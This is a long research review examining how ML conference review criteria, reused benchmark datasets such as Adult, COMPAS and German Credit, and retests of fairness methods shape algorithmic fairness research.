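Both papers are on topic. ICML lists fairness under "trustworthy machine learning", and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* includes "socio-technical aspects of AI". ICML reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. An overall score of 4, a weak accept, is for a technically solid paper that advances at least one sub-area of AI and that others are likely to build on.

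The constraint paper suits these criteria well. Under ICML's criteria, claims should be "supported by reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", and the student has a theorem, code and three tables. Readers already know the metrics and datasets, so half a page is enough to set up the problem. NeurIPS lists improved fairness among the results that can make a paper original. The criteria don't require the student to say who recorded the labels or whether anyone wants the model, although a reviewer may ask.

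The student's main risk is that so many similar papers exist. A reviewer may think that the constraint is too close to earlier ones or that three datasets are too few. The student can respond to the second objection by adding a dataset, because NeurIPS lets authors report new results in their replies, and running existing code on a fourth public dataset may take a day.

The welfare-office study is harder to get into ICML. Nobody can rerun six months of observation, and the transcripts have to stay private because the researcher promised the caseworkers confidentiality. In 2025, ICLR gave source code, complete proofs and descriptions of data processing as examples of what authors might include in an optional reproducibility statement. In the same eight pages that the student fills with a theorem and tables, the researcher also has to explain the benefit rules, the office's routines and the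 interview method to readers who know none of them, and quote enough of the interviews to be convincing.

If a reviewer then objects that one office proves little, the researcher can argue but can't add a second office, because that would take another six months and ICML's discussion with authors lasted two weeks in 2026. An open-minded reviewer could still recommend accepting the study, since ICML asks whether the methods suit the claims, accepts specialised impact and counts application to a real-world use case as a possible source of originality.

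NeurIPS (2026) went further, asking authors to choose a contribution type to encourage a wider range of papers and telling reviewers to read the criteria differently for each type. The type closest to the welfare-office study is "Use-Inspired". Its use case must come from the existing needs of people outside the NeurIPS community, and reviewers should expect data from outside the standard benchmarks. A new way of framing a familiar problem can count as original. A constraint paper built around a convenient dataset would do badly by these criteria.

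But a Use-Inspired paper must also "provide insights to guide methods development". The researcher could do this by proposing a score that accounts for how busy caseworkers are. If the researcher instead finds that the office needs more staff and that the score hardly matters, the paper offers little to someone who builds models. The other possible type is "Negative Results", which requires a finding that contradicts something many readers believe. The author must choose between the two before submitting, because nobody can change a paper's type afterward.

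If the student's theorem is strong enough, an easier fallback is to drop all three datasets, because reviewers of "Theory" papers may not penalise a lack of experiments.

### What highly cited papers present as valuable

Published papers show what authors thought would succeed, not just what a conference's rules permit. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose these conferences because researchers' reputations depend on getting into them, so authors write to please the reviewers.

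Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the papers sentence by sentence. They marked every value, meaning any property that a sentence presented as desirable in research. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, and added other values as they met them. By the end they had annotated more than 3,500 sentences and found 59 values that the papers promoted. These were the most common:

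| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team was looking for such values from the start.

The team also graded how each paper justified its project. Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no societal need, 17 named one without showing how the work connected to it, 11 made some attempt to show the connection, and four did so rigorously. Ninety-eight did not mention that the work might do harm, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it.

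The papers consistently used "performance" to mean correctness averaged over individual predictions, with each prediction counting equally. A model can score well on this average while doing badly for a small group. "Novelty" mostly meant a new technique or theorem. Very few authors recommended their paper for applying an existing method somewhere new, offering a philosophical argument or making measurable progress on a social problem.

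Pairs of annotators worked on 40% of the papers to measure agreement. They agreed on values 87.0% of the time, but most values are absent from most papers, so two annotators would often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.45 for values, which the team calls moderate, 0.60 for the grading of societal need and 0.79 for the grading of possible harm. Annotators also ranked the values by frequency in much the same order, with a Kendall's W of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. The overall order of values is therefore more reliable than any judgement about a single paper.

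The study covers machine learning in general, so it provides little direct evidence about fairness papers, though it does describe the papers they compete with at these conferences. It also cannot separate the preferences of reviewers from those of readers, because every paper in the sample had passed review and then attracted many citations. Without rejected and little-cited papers for comparison, the study cannot show whether reviewers insisted on performance, authors merely expected them to, or readers later preferred papers that stressed it.

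When a paper doesn't discuss society, the reason is also unclear. Birhane and colleagues favoured conference papers partly because the limited space makes authors choose what to emphasise, so the omission may reflect the space as much as the author's concerns. The papers also predate the impact statements that ICML now requires. The team's larger conclusion, that researchers define these values in ways that centralise power, is an interpretation that a reader could dispute while accepting every count.

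*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports the general picture. The team classified 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, covering 86 venues and 32 subfields. Two of the researchers labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, and the team used the labelled sentences to build word lists that detect each value. On sentences held back for testing, the lists had F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

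Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Those in human-computer interaction and the ethics of computer science were less likely than abstracts in traditional subfields to discuss novelty, efficiency or simplicity, and more likely to mention openness. Over the decade, AI researchers came to mention seven of the ten values more often in their abstracts.

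Computer scientists evidently do not all promote the same values in their abstracts, which makes it less likely that conference publication alone produces the emphasis on performance. But the word lists capture only what authors chose to promote there. Jiang and colleagues have not yet linked the values to citations or funding, and they warn against using their data to decide which papers to accept.

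### What reviewers seem to prefer

Review forms show more directly what reviewers have to consider. Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 6,410 submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023 for *Is this Idea Novel?*, which tests whether AI models can judge novelty. Reviewers in those years scored novelty under two headings, "Technical Novelty and Significance" and "Empirical Novelty and Significance". A reviewer could have credited the welfare-office study with an empirical finding, but the form had no separate heading for a new argument about what fairness requires of a benefits office. The 2026 criteria at ICML and NeurIPS are broader because they also count new insights into existing methods.

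Schopf and Färber also give a rough idea of how much these judgements vary. They discarded every paper whose novelty scores differed by more than one point, which left 3,535, or 55%. This may exaggerate the disagreement among reviewers, because it also removed papers that everyone rated low for technical novelty but high for empirical novelty. Even so, researchers who spend a year on a paper can't count on reviewers to agree about how novel it is.

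Several researchers argue that reviewers and authors share too narrow an idea of good research. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) write in *Rigor in AI* that people in the field usually take "rigour" to mean methodological rigour. People who use the word this way judge a paper by whether its mathematics is correct, its benchmarks are large or complex, it compares enough competing methods, and it expresses the phenomenon in numbers or formulas, which more qualitative work does not do.

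Olteanu and colleagues would also have reviewers ask what background knowledge a project relies on, which norms shaped it, whether its concepts are clear, how it reports its findings and whether its conclusions follow from them. Such a reviewer would ask the student why equal error rates are the right idea of fairness and what the labels in the three datasets really record. A reviewer who only checked the proof would ask neither question. The welfare-office researcher would also have to show that 30 interviews in one office support the paper's conclusions about scores.

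Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, describes a "complexity premium" in reviewing. On this account, reviewers treat large models, elaborate training and intricate theory as signs of depth, and undervalue simple experiments that isolate why something works. Diaz-Rodriguez advises reviewers not to reject a paper mainly because it lacks a record score or a fully general theorem. This advice would help a student with a simple constraint and a sharp prediction about when it will fail. It would help the welfare-office researcher less, because Diaz-Rodriguez still expects researchers to validate their ideas through experiments on models.

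Both papers argue from published literature and experience, and neither counts reviews. Interviews give some support to the view that the pressure varies by subfield. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, the public rankings of language models by test score. The natural language processing researchers reported pressure to compare their work with the best existing system, while those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported none. This is weak evidence of a difference between subfields, because only three of the eight worked on language, recruitment began in one Canadian department, and none of the questions concerned fairness.

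Evidence about how conferences treat qualitative papers comes mostly from researchers' own accounts. Birhane and colleagues, whose own study is largely qualitative, write that scholarship on the values of machine learning is often dismissed because it seems far from prestigious research and quantifiable results. They also expected quantitative readers to think their study was imprecise because its subject is, and they defended their choice of papers at length. None of this work compares acceptance rates for qualitative and quantitative papers of similar quality, so a shortage of qualitative papers at ICML could mean that reviewers reject them or that few people submit them.

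### The case for short papers and common tests

If the student's constraint does not work, somebody else can find out within days by running the code on the same three datasets. Readers can also compare it directly with any rival constraint published later. A reader of the welfare-office study mostly has to trust one person's account of a place that outsiders cannot enter. Diaz-Rodriguez, who thinks the field relies too heavily on benchmarks, agrees that benchmark papers make transparent comparisons and show where and how well a method works.

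The format has other advantages. A volunteer with four papers to review can read each one carefully if it is eight pages long, but would probably skim if it were forty. In 2026, ICML scheduled 92 days between submission and decision, so authors soon learn what is wrong with a paper. It also decided to publish each accepted paper's original version, reviews and discussion, so anyone can see reviewers' objections and the authors' replies.

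Anonymous review helps researchers without famous names. *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 5,027 submissions to a major computer science conference as evidence that anonymous review reduces bias.

The conference format helps researchers correct errors on questions that a shared dataset can answer. Someone who reruns a paper's code may catch a programming error or a lucky split of the data, but will not learn that caseworkers ignore the algorithm's score on quiet days. Critics of the field can therefore accept that the format corrects some kinds of error well and still object that it misses others.

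### Papers and reviews written with AI

Generative AI has added to reviewers' workload. In 2026, ICML complained about authors who split their work into thin contributions, and said that generative AI makes the problem worse. ICLR reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among its reviewers. It says that machine learning conferences attribute much of the recent surge in submissions to papers with no author qualified to review. For 2027, ICLR will limit each person to 20 papers, at most one of which may lack an author qualified to review.

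The second limit could also affect people ICLR did not have in mind. A sociologist new to machine learning would probably not qualify as a reviewer. They could still submit the welfare-office study, but would need a machine learning coauthor to submit a second study like it.

Reviewers use AI as well. ICLR ran two AI detectors on all its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written, so the chairs could consider this when judging a review's quality. ICLR (2025) allows authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) describes two policies that ran side by side, one forbidding language models in reviewing and the other permitting limited uses, such as help with understanding a paper. NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2026 on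 how reviewers use language models.

AI makes papers that propose fairness constraints much less work to produce, since it can write code, run tests on public data and help with proofs. It can also transcribe interviews with caseworkers, but someone still has to spend six months in their office. Nobody has yet measured how conferences are responding. If they keep accepting constraint papers at the same rate, fairness research will shift further towards them. Reviewers may instead grow tired of papers that anyone can produce in a week and come to value fieldwork more.

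AI-assisted reviewing could also change which papers count as original. Schopf and Färber found that the models they tested gave reasons much like human reviewers' but significantly different novelty scores.

### Length, speed, training and criteria

A critic who blames "the conference system" for the number of constraint papers may mean the page limit, the pace, the reviewers' training or the criteria, and each needs a different remedy.

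No known study isolates the effect of page limits. Existing records are of little help because everyone who submits to ICML in a given year has the same eight-page limit, and a conference with a different limit usually has different reviewers too. NeurIPS, which already runs randomised trials of its review process, could test the effect by offering a random half of willing authors twelve pages and seeing which papers benefit.

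The evidence on speed is anecdotal. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 people, mostly academics in AI and human-computer interaction, about posting papers online before review. One doctoral student recalled being able to spend a year on a good problem, but said "now we sort of have to look for some low-hanging fruit". The student was talking about social media hype and the fear of missing out, so a later conference deadline might not have relieved the pressure.

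Reviewers' training is a plausible cause because the conferences recruit reviewers largely from their own authors, and ICML looks for area chairs with breadth across the sub-areas of machine learning. Someone who has never done fieldwork may be unable to tell a careful study of an office from a careless one, even if the paper is long. Jiang and colleagues and Sadeghi and colleagues found differences between subfields that fit this explanation, but the differences also fit others. For example, people who like numbers may be more likely to choose a quantitative subfield.

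The new contribution types at NeurIPS offer the best opportunity to test the effect of review criteria, because they changed how reviewers should judge papers while the conference kept its short format. A researcher could compare outcomes for fieldwork papers in 2026 with those for similar papers in 2025. The comparison would need submission figures as well as acceptances, since a contribution type that includes real-world use cases may also attract authors who would previously have submitted elsewhere.

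## Shared datasets, benchmarks and citations

Researchers who developed a new fairness constraint between 2014 and 2021 were most likely to test it on the Adult, COMPAS or German Credit datasets. All three had become benchmarks, which are shared datasets and scores for comparing methods.

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Respondents to a US census survey in 1994 | Defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 | Borrowers at a bank in southern Germany, 1973 to 1975 |
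| Usual task | Predict who earns more than $50,000 | Predict who faces a new arrest within two years | Predict who pays every instalment on time |
| Fairness articles using it | 118 | 81 | 35 |

For *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to June 2021, and found 558 articles with fairness, bias or a related word in the title. Of the 226 datasets they documented, more than 100 appeared in a single article and only nine appeared in ten or more. The Adult dataset appeared in about a fifth of the articles. Because the 558 articles include theory papers and studies of images and text, Adult's share must be larger among papers that test classifiers on tabular data.

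### How a dataset becomes the default

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated the Adult dataset to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, in 1996, as a general test for learning programs. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces its later use. The earliest fairness paper they know of that used Adult appeared in 2009, and used it partly because it records protected attributes. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues used it in a much-cited paper on learning fair representations of data. Their method became a standard baseline, so researchers who wanted to outperform it had a reason to use Adult too. Two popular software packages, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, then included Adult as a ready-made example. By 2021, Ding and colleagues had found more than 300 fairness papers that used it.

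*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) explains why later researchers keep using the same datasets. Reviewers may reject a paper that lacks a comparison with established benchmarks, so leaving out a common dataset is "a dangerous gamble". Researchers may also have less than a week to run an extra experiment for a reviewer, so they need data about people, with demographic labels, that they can download immediately. COMPAS meets these requirements, and ProPublica's investigation had already made it famous. Each new paper that uses it then adds another result for later papers to compare with and cite.

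Researchers also have a more respectable motive for using a familiar dataset. Fabris and colleagues note that it shows readers that the researchers did not make up data to suit their algorithm.

Bao and colleagues base this account on their experience as authors and reviewers, and nobody has counted how many papers reviewers reject for omitting a benchmark. But some authors explain why they chose their data. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges Bao and colleagues' objections to COMPAS but still reports results on it, because the paper's method improves on one that earlier researchers had tested on that dataset. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses Adult and COMPAS because they are the two most popular datasets in the field, and cites a survey by Fabris and colleagues as evidence. That survey questioned the use of these datasets as defaults, and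 Fabris co-wrote both it and the 2021 paper.

Machine learning researchers outside fairness also concentrate on a few datasets. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) studied machine learning as a whole from 2015 to 2020, using Papers With Code, a catalogue of papers and datasets. It measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if the papers on a task use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020, the median task scored 0.60. South Africa, which had the most unequal incomes of any country in the World Bank figures the paper cites, scored 0.63.

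The coefficient rose by an estimated 0.113 in five years, after adjusting for the size and age of each task, though it rose less in language research. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found a similar pattern in a sample of datasets with first results in 2018. Among the language datasets, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as all the others combined.

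These figures suggest that fairness researchers brought the habit with them from machine learning. They also suggest that creating more datasets may not be enough to change it. In most tasks that Koch and colleagues studied, researchers had created more datasets than they had borrowed from other tasks, but they used the borrowed ones more.

### What is wrong with the three defaults

The Adult dataset contains good data, collected by trained census interviewers from a representative sample, but no lender or agency needs to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The threshold also distorts the results. The median income that year was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for black Americans and the 89th for women.

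A model could therefore predict "no" for every woman and be right about 89% of the time. An ordinary model trained on Adult is 85% accurate overall, but 91.4% accurate for black people and 92.7% accurate for women, whereas models more often do worse on groups that have suffered discrimination.

To find out how much the threshold mattered, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from census records, which give each person's actual income. They then varied the threshold from about $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three well-known methods for making a model fairer. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than at one near $50,000. A researcher who tested only on Adult would tend to conclude that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly, because of the dataset's $50,000 threshold rather than the method being tested.

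The main difficulty with COMPAS is knowing what the columns mean. Part of the difficulty is that rearrest is not the same as reoffending. Bao and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and criminal justice researchers and practitioners, point out that a dataset can show rearrests only for defendants who were released. If judges detain black and white defendants at different rates, the people with usable outcomes are a skewed sample. The two-year follow-up also counts arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, although a pretrial score is meant to predict behaviour before then.

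Some papers confuse good outcomes with bad ones. A member of Bao and colleagues' team had reviewed several manuscripts that treated a high-risk label as the outcome defendants would prefer, because the dataset codes it as "positive". Equal opportunity, which in lending gives people who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, then gives people who will be rearrested the same chance of a label that may keep them in jail. Other papers count granting bail as a favourable decision, though many defendants cannot afford to pay it.

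Psychologists have studied risk scores like COMPAS for decades. They usually check a score across its whole range, and they have a 50-item list of what a study should report. Bao and colleagues advise fairness researchers to learn these standards if they want to say something about criminal justice, and to use well-designed simulations instead of COMPAS if they only want to show that an algorithm works.

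In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed that the documentation for German Credit had assigned the wrong meanings to several codes. The column for foreign workers was reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a German bank appeared to be German. Reversing these labels does not affect a model's accuracy, but another error matters a great deal for fairness. The dataset combines sex and marital status in one column, and one of its codes covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced, so researchers cannot reliably determine borrowers' sex from it.

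A corrected version appeared in the same repository in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues list papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex from German Credit as a protected attribute. Where those papers report a gap between men and women, the researchers cannot identify the two groups being compared.

The data also includes only people whose loans the bank approved. A model trained on it learns to tell good customers from bad ones among these borrowers, but has no information about applicants the bank rejected.

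### Which groups researchers drop

In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined how researchers prepare datasets for fairness experiments. They started from Fabris and colleagues' survey and selected 142 publications on fair classification with tabular data. These publications used 36 datasets in 280 paper-dataset combinations. For each combination, the team read the paper, its appendices and any code they could find.

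A comparison of the protected attributes in the data with those named in human rights declarations and anti-discrimination law showed that none of the 36 datasets recorded religion or belief. Three recorded disability or health, but no paper in the sample used either as a protected attribute. Wealth and class were more often available, but researchers mostly ignored them or treated them as something to predict.

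COMPAS appeared in 69 of the 142 publications. The dataset has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of the 59 papers that gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled race, 38 deleted some groups, 20 merged some and one kept the data as they were. In 53 of these papers, only two groups remained, most commonly African-American and Caucasian. Only the paper that used the full data kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups.

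Researchers have some reason to delete groups from a dataset. Many methods are easier to apply to two groups, and Ferrara showed that scores for very small groups are mostly noise. But deleting a group limits what researchers can claim, and Simson and colleagues found that few papers describe how they handle protected attributes and fewer justify it.

Poor documentation extends well beyond race. Source code was available for 39% of the 280 combinations. In half of the 262 that involved a prediction task, readers could not be certain which features the model used. Ten of the 22 papers on German Credit reported extracting sex from the dataset.

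The team then tested whether these choices change results, using Bank Marketing, a dataset about telephone sales at a Portuguese bank. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways. Some treated age as the protected attribute and divided people at different ages, while others used job or marital status. The team trained 13 models on each version and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings by fairness, measured by equalised odds, had an average correlation of only 0.04, and one model was second-fairest on one version and second-least fair on another.

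Two papers that both report fairness "on Bank" may have measured different things. This undermines the usual reason for accepting an old and flawed dataset as a benchmark, which is that it makes new results comparable with earlier ones.

The 142 publications go up to 2021. Simson and colleagues checked papers from 2023 and found much the same habits, except that researchers had quickly taken up a replacement for the Adult dataset.

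### Folktables and FairGround

That replacement is Folktables, which Ding and colleagues released with their critique. It is a software package that draws on a much larger and newer census survey and offers five prediction tasks:

- income
- employment
- public health insurance
- moving house
- commuting time

Each task has a separate dataset for every state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, for a total of 255 datasets per task. The national income data for 2018 cover about 1.66 million people, compared with 48,842 in Adult.

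The range of states matters because results vary widely among them. One standard adjustment for demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. Models that satisfied parity in the state whose data they were trained on often did not in others.

But Ding and colleagues kept the $50,000 threshold for the main income task so that the task could replace Adult, though they also provided other thresholds. Inflation and growth had made this threshold less extreme by 2018, when about 37% of the people in the data earned more. *Smallset Timelines* (2022), which used Folktables to study how researchers prepare data, concluded that authors need to report both the threshold they chose and the people they filtered out.

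Later papers can easily return to the old habit of relying on a single setup. For example, *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) describes its income task as California data from 2018 with the $50,000 threshold. This is an ordinary use of Folktables, but it covers only one of the hundreds of combinations of state, year and threshold that the package was built to provide.

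Researchers tend to use new datasets alongside the old ones instead of replacing them. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, includes recent census data as well as Adult, COMPAS and German Credit.

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) responded to the field's narrow range of data by introducing FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets. Each dataset has notes on its origin and protected attributes, and a software package prepares all of them in a standard, adjustable way. Pairing the datasets with different protected attributes gives 136 test cases. The team trained 5,440 models on these cases and found that no method for improving fairness consistently outperformed the others.

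Few researchers can run every case, so the team also selected smaller sets, the smallest of which has five cases. A program adds one case at a time, choosing the case whose results correlate least with those of the cases already selected, so a method can't do well on the whole set just by suiting one kind of data. Nearly 60% of the 44 datasets come from the United States, though some of the selected sets allow only one dataset per country.

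Using FairGround would have prevented or exposed several of the problems described above. Its standard preparation makes results comparable again, and a method that works only at Adult's odd threshold would fail on other cases. But when a method can handle only two groups, as was true of all seven methods in the team's experiment, FairGround by default still reduces protected attributes to a majority and a minority. Simson and colleagues themselves warn that FairGround might encourage "a benchmarking culture overly focused on quantitative and superficial notions of fairness".

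On this evidence, a better benchmark improves the data researchers reuse but doesn't break the loop. Folktables spread quickly because a researcher could swap it for Adult in an afternoon and keep the task, the metric and the structure of the paper. Five well-chosen FairGround cases could become the next default in the same way, and reviewers might then expect to see them. That would be a real gain for the constraint paper, but it wouldn't help the study of caseworkers in a welfare office, which has no score to compare with other studies.

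People who build new kinds of data face the same expectation. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 30 people who had built image, language or mixed datasets with fairness in mind. Several wanted to show that their data were useful by comparing them with an existing benchmark, but they had built the data because no suitable benchmark existed. One, who had collected images from many parts of the world, said, "You are arguing in circles." Others had asked people of different backgrounds to label subjective material and wanted to preserve the labelers' disagreements, but reviewers might still ask for a measure of agreement and treat a low figure as a sign of poor data.

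### Bias benchmarks for language models

Language models produce text rather than loan decisions, so their developers need other tests. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2021. It consists of tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions, each about two people from different social groups. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to choose which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include this information, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. Another version adds a sentence that identifies who was uncomfortable, and the answer sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

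BBQ gives an accuracy for each kind of question and a bias score. For the questions that nobody can answer, the bias score is:

$$(1-\text{accuracy})\times\left(2\times\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{answers that pick a person}}-1\right)$$

Suppose a model faces 1,000 such questions, declines to guess on 980 and picks the stereotyped person in the other 20. Its accuracy is 98% and its bias score is 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means it always follows the stereotype. The score is low because the model rarely guesses, even though every guess followed the stereotype. This scoring is sensible for a quiz, but a company that wants the model to summarise job applications, where it can't decline to answer, would learn more from the 20 guesses.

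Anthropic and OpenAI both published BBQ results with models they released in 2025. Scores on a familiar test let outsiders compare models, which is the same reason authors give for using COMPAS. BBQ covers more demographic categories than the tabular datasets, since it includes religion and disability.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer a way to decide what such a score can support. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed to justify conclusions drawn from intelligence and school tests. In their notation, M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is a set of further assumptions and I is the conclusion:

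$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

A researcher should state the conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each assumption, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Even the modest conclusion that a model would do equally well on more questions of the same kind normally requires enough test questions that are independent of the model and randomly sampled from the population of interest.

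Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their conditions to an image benchmark and a sociological one, but the conditions are also easy to apply to BBQ. BBQ has plenty of questions, but they have been public for years, so a developer has to check that the model did not train on them. The questions were also written by hand from templates, so they are not a sample of what people ask a chatbot. A good score supports the claim that a model avoids certain stereotypes in short quizzes. To claim that the model treats job applicants fairly, a developer would need evidence from job applications.

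LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, cite work by Blodgett and colleagues on gender and cultural stereotypes in common older language benchmarks. They also cite Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), who surveyed research on gender bias and found that most of it covered only English and treated gender as binary, and that its metrics were often incoherent.

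LaCroix and Luccioni go further, arguing that no benchmark could measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers, and philosophers disagree about which moral answers are correct and even about whether any are. They recommend asking which values a system reflects and whose they are. This is a strong objection to ranking models by how ethical they are, but it leaves room for narrower tests. A test can check whether a model blames the grandfather when the text doesn't say who had trouble, and judging that answer wrong doesn't require a theory of ethics.

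### What strangers can check

Much of the evidence against the defaults exists because the data were public. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) used ProPublica's files to show that the reporters had applied their two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. As a result, they kept too many reoffenders, and the recidivism rate looked higher than it was. Chouldechova's explanation of the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe also used ProPublica's data. Ding and colleagues could test Adult's threshold because the Census Bureau had kept and documented the original survey, and Simson and colleagues could rerun the Bank experiments because anyone can download the dataset.

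Sharing datasets also widens access to research. Koch and colleagues worry about the influence of a few rich institutions, but acknowledge that those institutions pay to collect and label data that everyone else can then use. A student with a laptop can use that data to challenge a result from a large company. Koch and colleagues also say that some concentration on the same benchmarks is healthy, since a community has to work with a benchmark for a while to learn whether it measures anything useful.

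But checking was slow, and researchers did not always act on the results. German Credit had been public for 25 years when Grömping corrected it, and papers kept using the false sex variable afterwards. Barenstein observed that researchers were using the COMPAS files in more and more studies, apparently without examining them closely. The loop more reliably rewards using the data in a new method than checking the data.

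Some of the most serious objections depend on knowledge that is not in the data files. Bao and colleagues drew on surveys in which people said they missed hearings because of trouble with work, scheduling or transport, and on studies which found that many judges ignore recommendations based on the scores. A week-long author response period is too short to acquire such knowledge.

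## Whether the reported gains in fairness hold up

If conferences reward small improvements on a fairness metric, many of those improvements should shrink or vanish when someone repeats the comparison more carefully. Several teams have repeated such comparisons since 2018. Most accepted the metrics as given and tested only whether one method beats another.

### Differences between random splits

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) tested four fairness methods and several ordinary classifiers on five datasets, including Adult, German Credit and two versions of the COMPAS data. The researchers repeated each test on ten random training-test splits. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and a single method's fairness score could vary widely between splits. On Adult, one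 method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness to women, but its fairness varied so much that the researchers hesitated to prefer it.

An invented example shows why this matters. A student compares a new constraint with an older one on loan data, using the gap between two groups in the share of good borrowers approved:

| Random split | Gap with the older method (percentage points) | Gap with the new method (percentage points) |
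|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

A paper that used only the first split could truthfully report that the new method cut the gap from five points to two. On the second split, the new method's gap is four times as large as the old method's, and the average gap across the two splits is the same for both methods.

Gaps move this much because they depend on small numbers of people. If a model approves a share p₀ of the n₀ good borrowers in one group and p₁ of the n₁ in the other, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is:

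$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}}$$

If one group has 800 good borrowers, the other has 200, and the true approval rate is 80% in both, the standard error of the difference between the observed approval rates is 3.2 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of five points or more, in either direction, about one time in nine.

Newer studies confirm the problem on real data. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew 1,000 people from a credit dataset, trained a model on them and compared its fairness on that sample with its fairness on the full dataset. It repeated this 10,000 times and found that fairness scores are highly sensitive to the sample. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) used 20 random splits of the COMPAS data. For one small group, a fixed limit on the fairness gap flagged unfairness in roughly half the splits, while a test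 that allowed for the group's size gave the same answer every time.

### Unequal models and unequal limits

The largest retest concerns a postprocessing method, published by Hardt and colleagues in 2016, that gives each group its own cut-off after training. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) write that the method prompted hundreds of papers claiming to improve on it, usually by altering the training data or adding a constraint to the training. Cruz and Hardt identify two faults in these papers' comparisons.

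Suppose a new method reaches 80% accuracy and leaves a four-point gap in error rates between groups, while postprocessing reaches 77% and leaves no gap. The new method may be more accurate because it started from a better model. The four-point gap may also contribute, since a looser limit normally allows higher accuracy. Popular software made it easy to compare methods with different gaps, because it could postprocess a model to exact equality but not to a chosen gap.

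Cruz and Hardt correct for both faults with a step they call unprocessing. They take the supposedly fairer model, drop the constraint and choose the cut-offs that make the model as accurate as possible. This recovers the unconstrained model. They can then postprocess that model until its gap matches the new method's, so that the two methods are compared from the same starting point and under the same limit.

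"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" trained 1,000 models on each of five Folktables tasks, using 50 settings for each combination of four standard learning algorithms and five fairness methods. Further experiments, including some on a medical survey, brought the total to 11,000 models. Each experiment took the model that was most accurate when its cut-offs were set without regard to fairness, then adjusted those cut-offs to reduce the gap in error rates between groups. At every size of gap, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as every other model, within the margin of error. One of the rival fairness methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on.

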